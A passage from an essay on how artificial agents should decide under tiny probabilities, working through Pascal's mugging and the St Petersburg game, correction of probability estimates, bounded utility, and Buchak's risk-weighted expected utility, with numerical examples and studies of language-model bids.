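The closest evidence is in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. The study ran each model at two temperatures, which control how random its answers are. At a temperature of 0, 25 models gave finite bids and the median was $20. At 0.7, 26 did and the median was $10. These bids look much like those of cautious people.

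Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21. With this limit, 25 models followed the expected value at the lower temperature and 26 did at the higher. In another version, each model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half offered $100 a game, the most they could afford for all 100 games.

No single threshold explains a model that bids $10 for the full game and $21 for the short one. Each counted result adds $1, so a $10 bid suggests that the model ignores results less likely than about 1 in 1,000, while a $21 bid requires it to count results as unlikely as about 1 in a million. The short game also never pays more than the full one, so the model bids more for the worse game. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low bids may come from learned habits about which numbers sound reasonable.

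They also tried telling the models to imagine being human. This moved 23 of 112 response patterns closer to what people do, but left 73 unchanged. An instruction to be cautious might work no better, though they did not test one. The study did not involve deception or real losses, and most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off. The newest model dated from April 2026.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered language models contracts and asked them to estimate their chance of success. At a given level of wealth, all the models quite consistently accepted a contract when their estimate was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. So a model can base its choices on a judgement of its own competence. Razdan's rule also requires that judgement to be accurate for failures that occur once in ten billion decisions.

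## Correcting for errors in probability estimates

An agent that misjudges small probabilities can correct its estimates instead of ignoring them. It can work out how the estimates tend to go wrong, adjust each one, and then maximise expected utility as before. Unlike a cutoff based on the risk of malfunction, this proposal changes only the probability estimates, not the decision rule.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

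An early version of the idea appears in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticises donors who roughly estimate how much good a donation would do and then act as though the estimate were correct. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

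To correct an estimate of an action's expected value, the agent needs a prior, which describes how valuable it expects actions of this kind to be before it sees any estimate. It treats the estimate as a measurement with random error. If the prior and the error both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the agent's best guess is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the estimate. The weights are proportional to the inverses of the variances (squared standard deviations) of the prior and the error, so the less precise the estimate, the closer the best guess is to the prior's mean.

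Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger's offer has an estimated value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. The corrected value is

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

After correction, an offer with an estimated value of 10 is worth about 0.1, and one with an estimated value of 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so the mugger makes his offer less attractive by promising more. A flat discount doesn't have this effect. An agent that gives an offer with estimated value X a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at X/10,000, which grows without limit as X increases.

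The result depends on the error growing with the promise. If the error's standard deviation stays at 10, the corrected value is X/101, and the agent accepts the mugger's offer when the promise is large enough. The result also depends on a very confident prior. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, points out that a normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^-22 times as likely as the mean, so the agent has almost ruled out the mugger's claim before hearing it. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for the mugger's case.

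Kaas argues that a probability has to come from a model of the world, so giving sensible answers is not enough reason to choose a normal prior. That seems right, but it means we still can't explain why, in the mugging from the first section, belief in the promise should fall as fast as the promised reward grows. Karnofsky's more modest main claim still holds, which is that rough estimates need a large correction and donors usually correct too little.

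Even estimates that are right on average need correcting if the agent picks the option with the highest one. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes options that are all truly worth 0. If there are ten and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. An agent that picks that option will usually be disappointed. The problem gets worse with more options, so it is serious for an agent that searches through thousands of unlikely ways to do immense good. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution. The adjustment works if the prior is correct, because the agent then expects no disappointment from whichever option it picks.

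### Two muggers Pascal cannot tell apart

Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) corrects the probability instead of the value. It continues the dialogue in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Pascal has accepted the long-shot offer and given up his wallet, worth 1 unit. His friend Arnauld urges him to plan now for the next mugger and to allow for the mistakes he will make in the alley. Pascal may misread the mugger's appearance or misjudge what it implies. If he estimates a probability at 10^-16 when it should be 10^-19, a bad deal will look like a good one.

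In the simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal will guess which type he has met, but his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, the probability he should use today in making his plan is

1/2 × 10^-16 + 1/2 × 10^-20 = 5.0005 × 10^-17.

The mugger asks Pascal for his estimate and promises 1.5 units divided by that number, so the offer always seems to be worth 1.5:

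| Pascal's estimate | Promised reward | Apparent value | Value when planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10^-20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | About 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should plan to refuse if he estimates a high probability that the mugger is honest, and to hand over the wallet if his estimate is low.

The size of the reward explains this result, which Pascal finds bizarre. His guess carries no information, so both muggers are equally likely to pay, but the shadier-looking one has had to promise 10,000 times as much. If they promised the same amount, Pascal would have no reason to prefer either.

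The plan also protects him very little. It halves the value of an offer after a high estimate, which is enough for him to turn down a mugger who offers a 50% return, but an offer that seems to be worth 100 units is still worth 50 after halving.

### Evidence about one's own reliability

Pascal objects that he would not be so foolish in the alley. If he knows that his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them there too and keep his probability at 5.0005 × 10^-17. Philosophers call information about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence, and Pascal proposes a general principle for using it. If the mugger is honest with probability q on the occasions when Pascal would estimate p, then when Pascal finds himself estimating p, he should assign probability q to the mugger's honesty.

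An agent that follows this principle doesn't need resolute choice, because its later judgement already includes the correction. But Pascal will now tell the mugger q instead of p. The mugger will promise 1.5/q units, so the offer really will be worth 1.5 units in expectation, and Pascal will pay every time.

The principle also conflicts with the standard view that an agent should update on all its evidence. The mugger's appearance is evidence, and a perfect reasoner would use it to reach a probability of 10^-16 or 10^-20. Pascal updates on his own estimate instead because he can't be sure of doing better.

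Arnauld replies that Pascal could also make a mistake in applying the correction. The correction is easy when the guess is worthless, but people can usually tell something from a stranger's manner, and Pascal would have to judge how much. An error in that judgement would need its own correction.

### Errors measured in orders of magnitude

In Russell's second model, Pascal has some skill at estimating probabilities. The model measures his errors in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a tiny probability, the base-10 log odds are about equal to the exponent, so 10^-16 becomes about −16. Pascal's errors are symmetric on this scale, so he is as likely to estimate ten times too high as ten times too low.

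Errors that are symmetric in orders of magnitude inflate expected utilities. If the right probability is 10^-15 and Pascal estimates 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 equally often, his average estimate is 3.7 × 10^-15, because an overestimate adds ten times as much to the average as an underestimate takes away. Expected utility is proportional to probability, so it is inflated by the same factor. If the right probability is 10^-16 and the errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the average estimate is about 1.5 × 10^-7, which is over a billion times too high.

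Russell takes this as a principled reason to expect overestimates of very small probabilities, and so to scale them down. But in the alley Pascal has a single estimate and needs the average of the probabilities that could have produced it, so the asymmetry raises the figure he should use. If he estimates 10^-15, and the right figure is equally likely to be 10^-16, 10^-15 or 10^-14, he should use their average, 3.7 × 10^-15. Only his prior could give him a reason to use a figure below his estimate.

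In Russell's example, the prior has a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, so Pascal is about 95% confident that the right probability lies between 10^-20 and 10^-12. His errors have a standard deviation of 3. When he estimates 10^-12, the weighted average gives

mean = (−16/4 − 12/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) = −14.77,

variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/9) = 2.77.

The middle of his corrected range is therefore about 1.7 × 10^-15, far below his estimate. But expected utility depends on the average probability, and the average of 10^y, when y follows a normal curve, has the logarithm

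−14.77 + (ln 10 / 2) × 2.77 = −11.58.

On average, the correct probability is 2.6 × 10^-12, so Pascal should raise his estimate. The correct probability has only a 5% chance of being above 10^-12, but that 5% accounts for about 98% of the average.

In Russell's draft, dated August 2022, Pascal instead cuts this estimate by a factor of 225 and refuses a hundredfold return. Using the inverse of the variance, 0.36, where the variance belongs reproduces all three of the draft's factors, so a coding error probably caused the discrepancy.

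| Pascal's estimate | Corrected probability | Change | Change in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 1.1 × 10^-11 | Cut by a factor of 9 | Cut by about 5,000 |
| 10^-12 | 2.6 × 10^-12 | Raised by a factor of 2.6 | Cut by 225 |
| 10^-20 | 9.1 × 10^-15 | Raised by about 900,000 | Raised by about 1,500 |

The correction moves every estimate nine-thirteenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, towards 4 × 10^-12, which is the average probability under the prior and the one Pascal would use if he had no estimate. It therefore raises any estimate below 4 × 10^-12, as about 90% of his estimates will be. The proposal was meant to help him resist muggers, but on these numbers it mostly makes him more willing to pay them. He refuses a hundredfold return only if his estimate is above about 3 × 10^-9, which will happen with roughly one mugger in fifty.

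He still considers an honest-looking mugger more likely to keep his promise than a shady one. The corrected probability for an estimate of 10^-10 is about 1,200 times that for 10^-20. But a mugger who raises his promise in proportion as the estimate falls offers ten billion times as much at 10^-20 as at 10^-10.

Wider errors make the correction stronger. But even if Pascal's estimates were worthless, he would cut an estimate of 10^-10 only to 4 × 10^-12, a factor of 25. Russell concludes that the discount is always finite, so a large enough promise will always outweigh it. Promising more doesn't weaken the mugger's case here, as it does in Karnofsky's model, because the probability that he is honest doesn't depend on the size of the promise.

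### What the agent must know about its errors

The calculation is easy for a machine because it takes only one weighted average per estimate, but the inputs are harder to get. The agent has to know how large its errors are, whether they tend to fall in one direction, and what range of probabilities to expect before it makes an estimate.

Small changes to that range can reverse the advice. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 instead of 2, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10^-12 by a factor of about 370 instead of raising it, and he would then refuse a hundredfold return. It is hard to imagine what evidence he could use to determine whether the honesty of self-described magicians varies by one order of magnitude or two.

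Correcting for a known tendency to overestimate changes Pascal's answer by much less than the size of the correction, because the answer depends mostly on his prior. With a standard deviation of 2 again, his typical overestimate would have to be by a factor of about 70 million before he should refuse a hundredfold return at an estimate of 10^-12.

The agent must also know how the estimate was made. Kaas warns that a forecaster may already have lowered a figure because it seemed too good to be true. If the agent then shrinks the figure again, it counts the same doubt twice.

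A weather forecaster can learn about errors by checking forecasts against the weather. This doesn't work for a forecast of 10^-12, because the event will almost certainly not happen whether the right figure is 10^-12 or 10^-20. An agent could test itself on probabilities it can calculate exactly, such as those of card deals, by guessing them before calculating them, but its errors about cards may be a poor guide to its errors in judging strangers.

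Russell thinks the correction is more useful in practice when nobody tailors the promise to the agent's beliefs, as in donors' choice between bed nets and a speculative project that might help far more people. Donors who know that they overrate remote possibilities should plan to discount them. They should also consider errors in their utilities, which Russell's models leave out.

In the long-shot offer, the agent knows the odds exactly, so it has nothing to correct and accepts for an expected gain of 99 units. If the 10^-16 were an estimate with Russell's prior and errors, the corrected probability would be 1.5 × 10^-13, and the prize's expected value would be about 154,000 units instead of 100. In the repeated hazard, the agent refuses the shortcut whether it knows the 10^-11 accident rate or has estimated it with the same prior and errors. If the rate is an estimate, the corrected rate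 is about 5 × 10^-12, and the expected loss of 5 units still outweighs the gain of 1. In the linked contracts, better probabilities don't reduce the number of combinations the agent has to compare.

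## Putting a ceiling on utility

If utility has an upper limit, a mugger's larger and larger promises eventually stop making a difference. A utility function is bounded if it has both an upper and a lower limit. An agent with a bounded utility function still maximises expected utility in the usual way, without ignoring any outcomes or changing any probabilities.

Suppose the St Petersburg game pays 2^n units if the first head comes on toss n, and the agent's utility has a ceiling of a million. Each of the first 19 possible results adds 1 unit to the expected utility, as it would without the ceiling. Every prize from the twentieth toss on counts as a million. Those results have a combined probability of 1/2^19, so they add about 1.9 units, and the whole game is worth about 20.9. Raising the ceiling to 10^12 increases the game's value only to about 41.

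A strict ceiling makes the agent indifferent between any two outcomes above it, even if one is far better. A curve that levels off avoids this. A designer could convert each uncapped value x into

u(x) = x / (1 + |x|/10^6),

which is almost equal to x for small values and approaches 10^6 without reaching it. The strict version is easier to calculate with and gives nearly the same answers in the test decisions.

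A ceiling also protects against promises believable enough to pass Razdan's threshold. If utility is capped at a million, the machine, which would lose 50 units by revealing its password, will do so only if the promise has a probability above 1 in 20,000. But Kosonen notes that a bounded agent will still give up something for any promise it does not rule out, and a mugger who keeps coming back may take everything.

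### Why some axioms require a ceiling

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, in the form given in the first section, covers lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. A finite set has a best member, so utility already has a ceiling. The question of a ceiling arises when there are infinitely many outcomes and the agent must rank lotteries that could end in any of them.

Kosonen explains why Continuity then requires a ceiling. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before, and a lottery L gives the kth outcome with probability 1/2^k. The expected utility of L is infinite. If a modest good B is better than nothing but worse than L, then by Continuity a small enough chance of L must be worse than B. But any chance of L, however small, has infinite expected utility and so is better than B. The agent must therefore give up either Continuity or the endless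 series. Similar reasoning about bad outcomes shows that Continuity also requires a floor.

Savage's axioms also imply a bound. An agent can do without one if it drops Continuity or ranks only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

Continuity gives a reason for a ceiling that doesn't depend on the mugger example, but it doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be. An agent with a ceiling of 10^30 satisfies Continuity and still accepts the long-shot offer.

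### The test decisions with a cap of a million

With utility capped at ±10^6, the prize in the long-shot offer adds 10^-16 × 10^6 = 10^-10 units of expected utility. The agent would have to give up 1 unit to accept the offer, so it refuses.

The same cap leads to the wrong choice in the repeated hazard. A loss of 10^12 counts as only 10^6, so the expected loss shrinks from 10 units to 10^-5. Each machine then takes the shortcut to gain 1 unit, even though the fleet still suffers the full losses.

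Other limits would pass both tests. The agent refuses the long-shot offer if its ceiling is below 10^16, and refuses the shortcut if its floor is below −10^11. A designer can set the ceiling and floor separately, which a probability threshold does not allow. But a low floor exposes the agent to threats. If the floor is −10^13, a threat with a probability of 10^-9 can make the agent give up as much as 10,000 units.

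The designer could instead apply the cap of ±10^6 to the whole fleet's total for the day. The fleet would then not take every shortcut, because doing so would put the total at the floor on 99.95% of days. Its best plan would be to take the shortcut a million times, at a total risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, and then stop, having reached the ceiling. This is still a mistake, but the average loss is a millionth as large.

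Applying a ceiling takes one comparison per outcome. The ceiling doesn't help with the linked contracts, because the agent's wealth would have to exceed e^1,000,000 before its logarithm reached the cap. For some agents, a ceiling makes the problem harder. An agent whose utility equals its total wealth can judge each contract alone, but capping the total makes utility no longer additively separable. By Camara's first theorem, no polynomial-time method then always finds the best set unless P = NP. Capping each contract separately would keep the problem easy, but that kind of cap leads each machine to take the shortcut.

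### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks good. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

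A theory that ranks such tickets must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness: for any sure thing, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize makes the chance better than the sure thing.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in a prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

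If a theory is not timid, some larger prize always makes up for the next slight drop in probability, so the chain of exchanges can continue down to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. The argument does not assume expected utility, so it also applies to rival rules.

An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no ceiling and timid if it has one. If each year is worth 1 unit up to a million years, and further years add nothing, the sixth exchange gives a million years with a probability of 0.994, for an expected utility of about 994,000 units. The seventh offers ten million years with a probability of 0.993, for an expected utility of about 993,000 units, so the agent declines it.

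This may seem sensible for one person's lifespan, but it is less so when the prize is other people's lives, as Barrett (2024) argues in *In Defence of Moderation*. In his example, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. A bounded theory favours saving the thousand if that already brings the world close enough to the ceiling. The ceiling therefore affects choices in which the better prize is likely, even though the intuition against long shots concerns tiny probabilities.

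Floors on utility have stranger effects than ceilings. Kosonen describes a coin toss in which heads creates a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. An alternative creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. Near the floor, the extra misery barely lowers utility, so the second lollipop can give the alternative the higher expected utility.

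Beckstead and Thomas add an argument against timidity in general. Their example begins with a 10% chance that a rescue saves 1,000 lives. The first change is that a rescue that would have saved 1,000 now usually saves 10,000, but one time in a hundred it partly fails and saves only 999. This looks clearly better. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and lowers the number saved in a partial failure by one. After 1,000 changes, a partial failure saves nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% must reject one of these changes.

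### Events the agent cannot affect

If utility has a ceiling, the value of an extra benefit depends on how much good there is already, including good that is far away or long past. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would not be trivial even if wonderful things had once happened in remote galaxies.

They show that every timid theory has a problem of this kind. Suppose one act has a tiny probability of creating some lives, and another has a probability a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. The second act is obviously better. Yet for some numbers, a timid theory does not rank it higher if lives may already exist in another galaxy in the same circumstances where the second act would succeed.

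A ceiling can even make an agent pursue long shots. In another of Barrett's cases, the world almost certainly contains ten billion happy lives, but there is a 10^-18 chance that it contains only one. The agent must choose between an act that adds 10^60 lives if the world has ten billion and an act that adds one life if the world has only one. If ten billion lives are close enough to the ceiling, the agent chooses the second act.

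A designer can avoid this by making a machine's utility depend only on what its own choices change. This excludes remote galaxies from the calculation, but it also excludes the other machines in the fleet, so each machine again judges the hazard alone.

### Better for no one

Suppose an agent acts on behalf of many people, ranks outcomes by everyone's total well-being, and has a utility that is a bounded function of that total. Kosonen proves that such an agent sometimes picks an option that is better for no one and worse for someone.

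For example, let the agent's utility be W/(W + 100), where W is total well-being, so that utility never reaches 1. Alice can have a well-being of 100 for certain, or toss a coin for 200 on heads and 60 on tails. If Alice were the only person, the agent would choose the coin toss, so suppose the toss is better for her. Now add other people whom the choice does not affect. Their well-being totals 900 if the coin lands heads and zero if it lands tails.

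| Option | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, certain 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Alice alone, coin toss | 200 | 60 | 0.521 |
| With the others, certain 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.705 |
| With the others, coin toss | 1,100 | 60 | 0.646 |

With the others present, the agent chooses the certain 100, which leaves Alice worse off and benefits nobody. Her possible win now comes when the total is already high, so it adds little utility, while her possible loss counts as much as before.

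A different bounded function would not help. If the agent accepted an even chance of gaining or losing 10 units of well-being at every total, each further 10 units would have to add at least as much utility as the last, and utility would have no ceiling. If it never preferred that gamble, utility would have no floor. So an agent with bounded utility sometimes favours the gamble and sometimes opposes it, depending on how other people are doing, regardless of which is better for Alice.

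The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to serve a large population. It is not a reason to prefer probability thresholds, however, because Kosonen finds that they also lead to choices that are worse for some people and better for none.

### Fitting the goal to the theory

Barrett objects that a ceiling changes what the agent is trying to achieve. He thinks each additional happy life matters morally as much as the last, and each additional life of suffering is as bad as the last. Someone may reasonably value outcomes that way, so a theory of rational choice ought to work for them without lowering the value of the trillionth life to make its advice tolerable.

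One reply separates utility from value, so that every life keeps its full value and the bend in the utility function represents caution about risk. That caution has to be extreme. In a coin-toss case from Beckstead and Thomas, an agent turns down an increase from 10^10 to 10^80 happy years on heads to avoid one extra second of misery on tails.

The designer of an artificial agent has a better reply. People have values before they hear of any theory, but a designer has to write the machine's utility function and may choose one with a ceiling. A ceiling correctly describes many jobs because they have a natural limit. If a machine's job is to deliver 200 parcels a day, there is nothing more to gain once all 200 have arrived.

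The reply is weaker when the designer's purpose has no limit. If its ceiling were low enough, a machine built to save lives would choose to save the 1,000 rather than take the likely chance of saving 10^27, and its designer might well object. Floors are even harder to defend, because few kinds of harm have a natural limit. A machine at a strict floor has no reason to stop a loss of 10^6 from growing to 10^12.

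### Accepting the long shot

Some philosophers would rather accept recklessness. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022 under the name of fanaticism. One argument for it relies on stochastic dominance, which one option has over another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and likelier to reach some. Barrett illustrates the argument with five equally likely states. A moderate option adds 1 life in every state, and a long shot adds 1,000 lives in the first state only. The number of lives elsewhere, which the agent cannot affect, also varies:

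| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the moderate option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely under both options. The remaining total is 1,000 with the long shot and 5 with the moderate option, so the long shot dominates. If lives elsewhere should make no difference to the choice, the long shot must also be better without them. The same construction, with more states, works for a prize of any probability.

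In Wilkinson's version, as Kosonen presents it, the background is independent of the agent's options and varies so widely that adding it makes the long shot dominant. The next premise is that if an option is better while the background is unknown, it must still be better given at least one thing the agent could learn about the background. A known, fixed background should not matter, so the long shot is better on its own. This argument does not apply to an agent with bounded utility, because even a fixed background matters to such an agent.

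These premises also lead the fanatic to a contradiction. A version of the St Petersburg game that pays $1 more on every result dominates the original, so it should be better. But a fanatic values the original above any finite prize, and therefore above anything the improved game could pay. By the assumption about learning, the improved game is then not better. Kosonen, who credits the point to Russell and Isaacs, concludes that Wilkinson's argument cannot be sound.

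The conflict also makes a fanatic exploitable. A fanatic who holds the improved game knows that, whatever it pays, they will then give $100 to exchange the winnings for a play of the original. So they pay $50 now to rule out the exchange, although they could have kept the improved game for free by refusing both offers. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, any reckless theory allows a game that is better than every one of its possible outcomes. They also show that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any finite outcome that is certain.

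Barrett concludes that we should reject fanaticism, though his preferred rule does so by ignoring small chances of making a very large difference to what would have happened anyway. Wilkinson objects that moderates are themselves "absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability". Barrett replies that the line between negligible and other probabilities is vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains, so we should not be surprised that none of the devil's exchanges seems to cross it. But a program needs a definite number. The reply also does not defend an agent with a ceiling, which may refuse an exchange when the chance of success is still 99%.

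An agent that follows Barrett's rule can also be money-pumped. Suppose it ignores a 5-point drop in probability but not a 10-point one. It starts with a certain million dollars and pays to exchange it for a 95% chance of a million plus a certain $50. It then pays to exchange that for a 90% chance of a million plus a certain $100, and finally pays to return to the certain million. An agent that maximises bounded expected utility satisfies all four axioms and cannot be money-pumped this way. Barrett acknowledges that bounds can avoid these inconsistencies, and leaves open the possibility that a ceiling may be the best form of moderation.

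## Weighting outcomes by their rank

An agent can also resist long shots by keeping its utilities and probabilities but combining them differently. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends one such rule, called risk-weighted expected utility. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and weights each improvement according to the chance of doing at least that well. Economists developed similar rules, known as rank-dependent utility, in the 1980s.

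Buchak starts from the idea that people can dislike risk for two reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally but dislikes the risk of getting nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Expected-utility theory can explain both preferences only if the second $50 is worth less to each of them than the first, which is true only of Alice.

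Under expected-utility theory, caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if this person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

### The risk function

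Let x₁ to xₙ be an option's outcomes, from worst to best. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last. The risk function r turns a probability into a weight. It never decreases, and it has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has a convex r, such as r(p) = p², which gives proportionally less weight to improvements that are less likely.

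Suppose that utility equals money and a gamble pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. The agent is sure of $1, has a 1/2 chance of at least $1 more, and a 1/4 chance of $2 beyond that. The expected value is 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = $2. If r(p) = p² replaces each of these probabilities, the gamble is worth 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = $1.375.

With this risk function, an option's value also equals the average result of the worse of two independent tries. A coin toss for $100 is worth $25, because both tries win only a quarter of the time. An agent with this r turns down Rabin's small bet, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000.

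### The Allais choices

Allais's case involves two separate choices:

| Option | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90% | – | 10% |
| L2 | 89% | 11% | – |
| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| L4 | – | 100% | – |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, an expected-utility maximiser prefers L1 to L2 only if $5 million has a utility above 1.1, and L4 to L3 only if that utility is below 1.1, so no utilities fit both preferences. With r(p) = p², an agent prefers L1 to L2 if the utility of $5 million is above 1.21, and L4 to L3 if it is below 2.99. Someone for whom $5 million has a utility of 2 therefore has both preferences.

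These preferences violate Independence. L1 and L2 share an 89% chance of nothing, and replacing it with an 89% chance of $1 million turns them into L3 and L4. The replacement matters to a risk-weighted agent because L4 guarantees $1 million, while L3 still leaves a 1% chance of nothing.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are wrongly described. Someone who gets nothing from L3 also regrets having refused a sure million, and if that regret counts as part of the outcome, the preferences no longer conflict with the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that redescribing outcomes this way may leave the theory with no real constraints. The reply also helps little in designing a machine that feels no regret.

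Richard Pettigrew objects that risk-weighted values are poor estimates. A bet that pays 100 on heads and another that pays 100 on tails are each worth 25 to an agent with r(p) = p², though one of them is bound to pay. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 6,250, compared with 5,000 for an agent that values each bet at 50. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that an option's value measures how good a means it is to the agent's ends and need not forecast its payoff. That seems right, since a designer who wants forecasts can still have the machine calculate the average payoff.

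### The test decisions with r(p) = p²

An agent that accepts the long-shot offer is sure of at least −1 and has a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 more. The offer is worth

−1 + (10^-16)² × 10^18 = −1 + 10^-14,

so the agent refuses. In the repeated hazard, the worst outcome is 1 − 10^12, and the agent has a 1 − 10^-11 chance of avoiding the loss. The shortcut is worth

1 − 10^12 + (1 − 10^-11)² × 10^12 ≈ −19,

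so each machine refuses it. Expected utility gives −9. The risk function counts the loss about twice, because either of two tries could bring it, and almost ignores the prize, because both tries would have to win.

The rule does better here than a probability threshold or a symmetrical cap of a million, either of which can make the agent ignore rare losses as well as rare prizes. With any convex r, the agent refuses the shortcut, because a convex r can only lower the shortcut's value below its expected −9. The agent still refuses when the fleet's choices are grouped. Grouping does affect long shots, but much less than it did with a threshold of 10^-10, under which an agent accepted once it expected about a million offers. With r(p) = p², the agent accepts only once it expects slightly more than 10^14 offers, which together give about a 1% chance of winning.

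The rule also values the St Petersburg game at $3. But if each prize is 4^n dollars instead of 2^n, the value is infinite again. In the long-shot offer, a prize of 10^34 units is worth (10^-16)² × 10^34 = 100, so the agent accepts. Because p² is positive whenever p is, a mugger can make up for any loss of weight by promising a larger prize. With unbounded utility, the rule is still reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

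A designer could stop this by making r zero below some probability. Kosonen's stochastic discounting treats gains this way, but it brings back the problem of justifying the threshold. Buchak's argument also gives no reason to prefer p² to another convex function. An agent with r(p) = p^1.1 is also cautious, but it accepts the original long-shot offer. Buchak holds that rationality permits many risk functions, just as it permits many utility functions, so the theory allows an agent to refuse long shots but does not require it to.

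A cautious agent is also easier to threaten. If a mugger threatens a loss of 10^18 units and the threat has a 10^-16 chance of being genuine, an expected-utility maximiser will pay up to 100 units to remove it, while an agent with r(p) = p² will pay up to 200.

### Other risks in the background

Bob refuses a coin toss only because he considers it alone. Suppose his lifetime income is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1 million, and he applies r(p) = p² to his total wealth. A toss for $100 then adds almost exactly $50 to the value of his prospects. This weighting values his total wealth at the average of the worse of two independent draws. Income nearly always determines which draw is worse, so the coin adds its average payoff.

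Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that Buchak's theory has to be applied to everything the agent cares about. They find that on one natural way of setting up the Allais choices at that scale, the theory is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. This weakens the case for the theory, because the examples that make it attractive are small, isolated gambles.

Background risk affects the long shot less, because the prize is much larger than most such risks. If the agent's other prospects are equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, the agent accepts the long shot only if that range exceeds about 3 × 10^16 units.

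### Plans that look worse later

Without Independence, an agent may make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. Suppose an agent has a ticket with an 89% chance of paying $1 million. If it does not pay, the agent can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain million gives L4, and planning to gamble gives L3. If r(p) = p², $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, then L4 is worth 1 and L3 is worth 0.990, so the agent plans to take the certain million. But if the ticket does not pay, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the certain million is still worth 1, so the agent would rather gamble.

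Now suppose the agent can either commit itself before the draw or wait, choose afterwards, and receive a bonus of 0.005. If it expects to gamble after waiting, waiting is worth 0.995, so it commits itself. It thereby turns down both free information and the bonus for accepting it, even though it could have waited, taken the million whatever the draw, and kept the bonus.

Rachael Briggs raised an objection of this type. Buchak's answer depends on how the agent chooses over time:

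- A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best at each moment. Buchak agrees that it is irrational, because it can choose a plan that is worse than another in every case.
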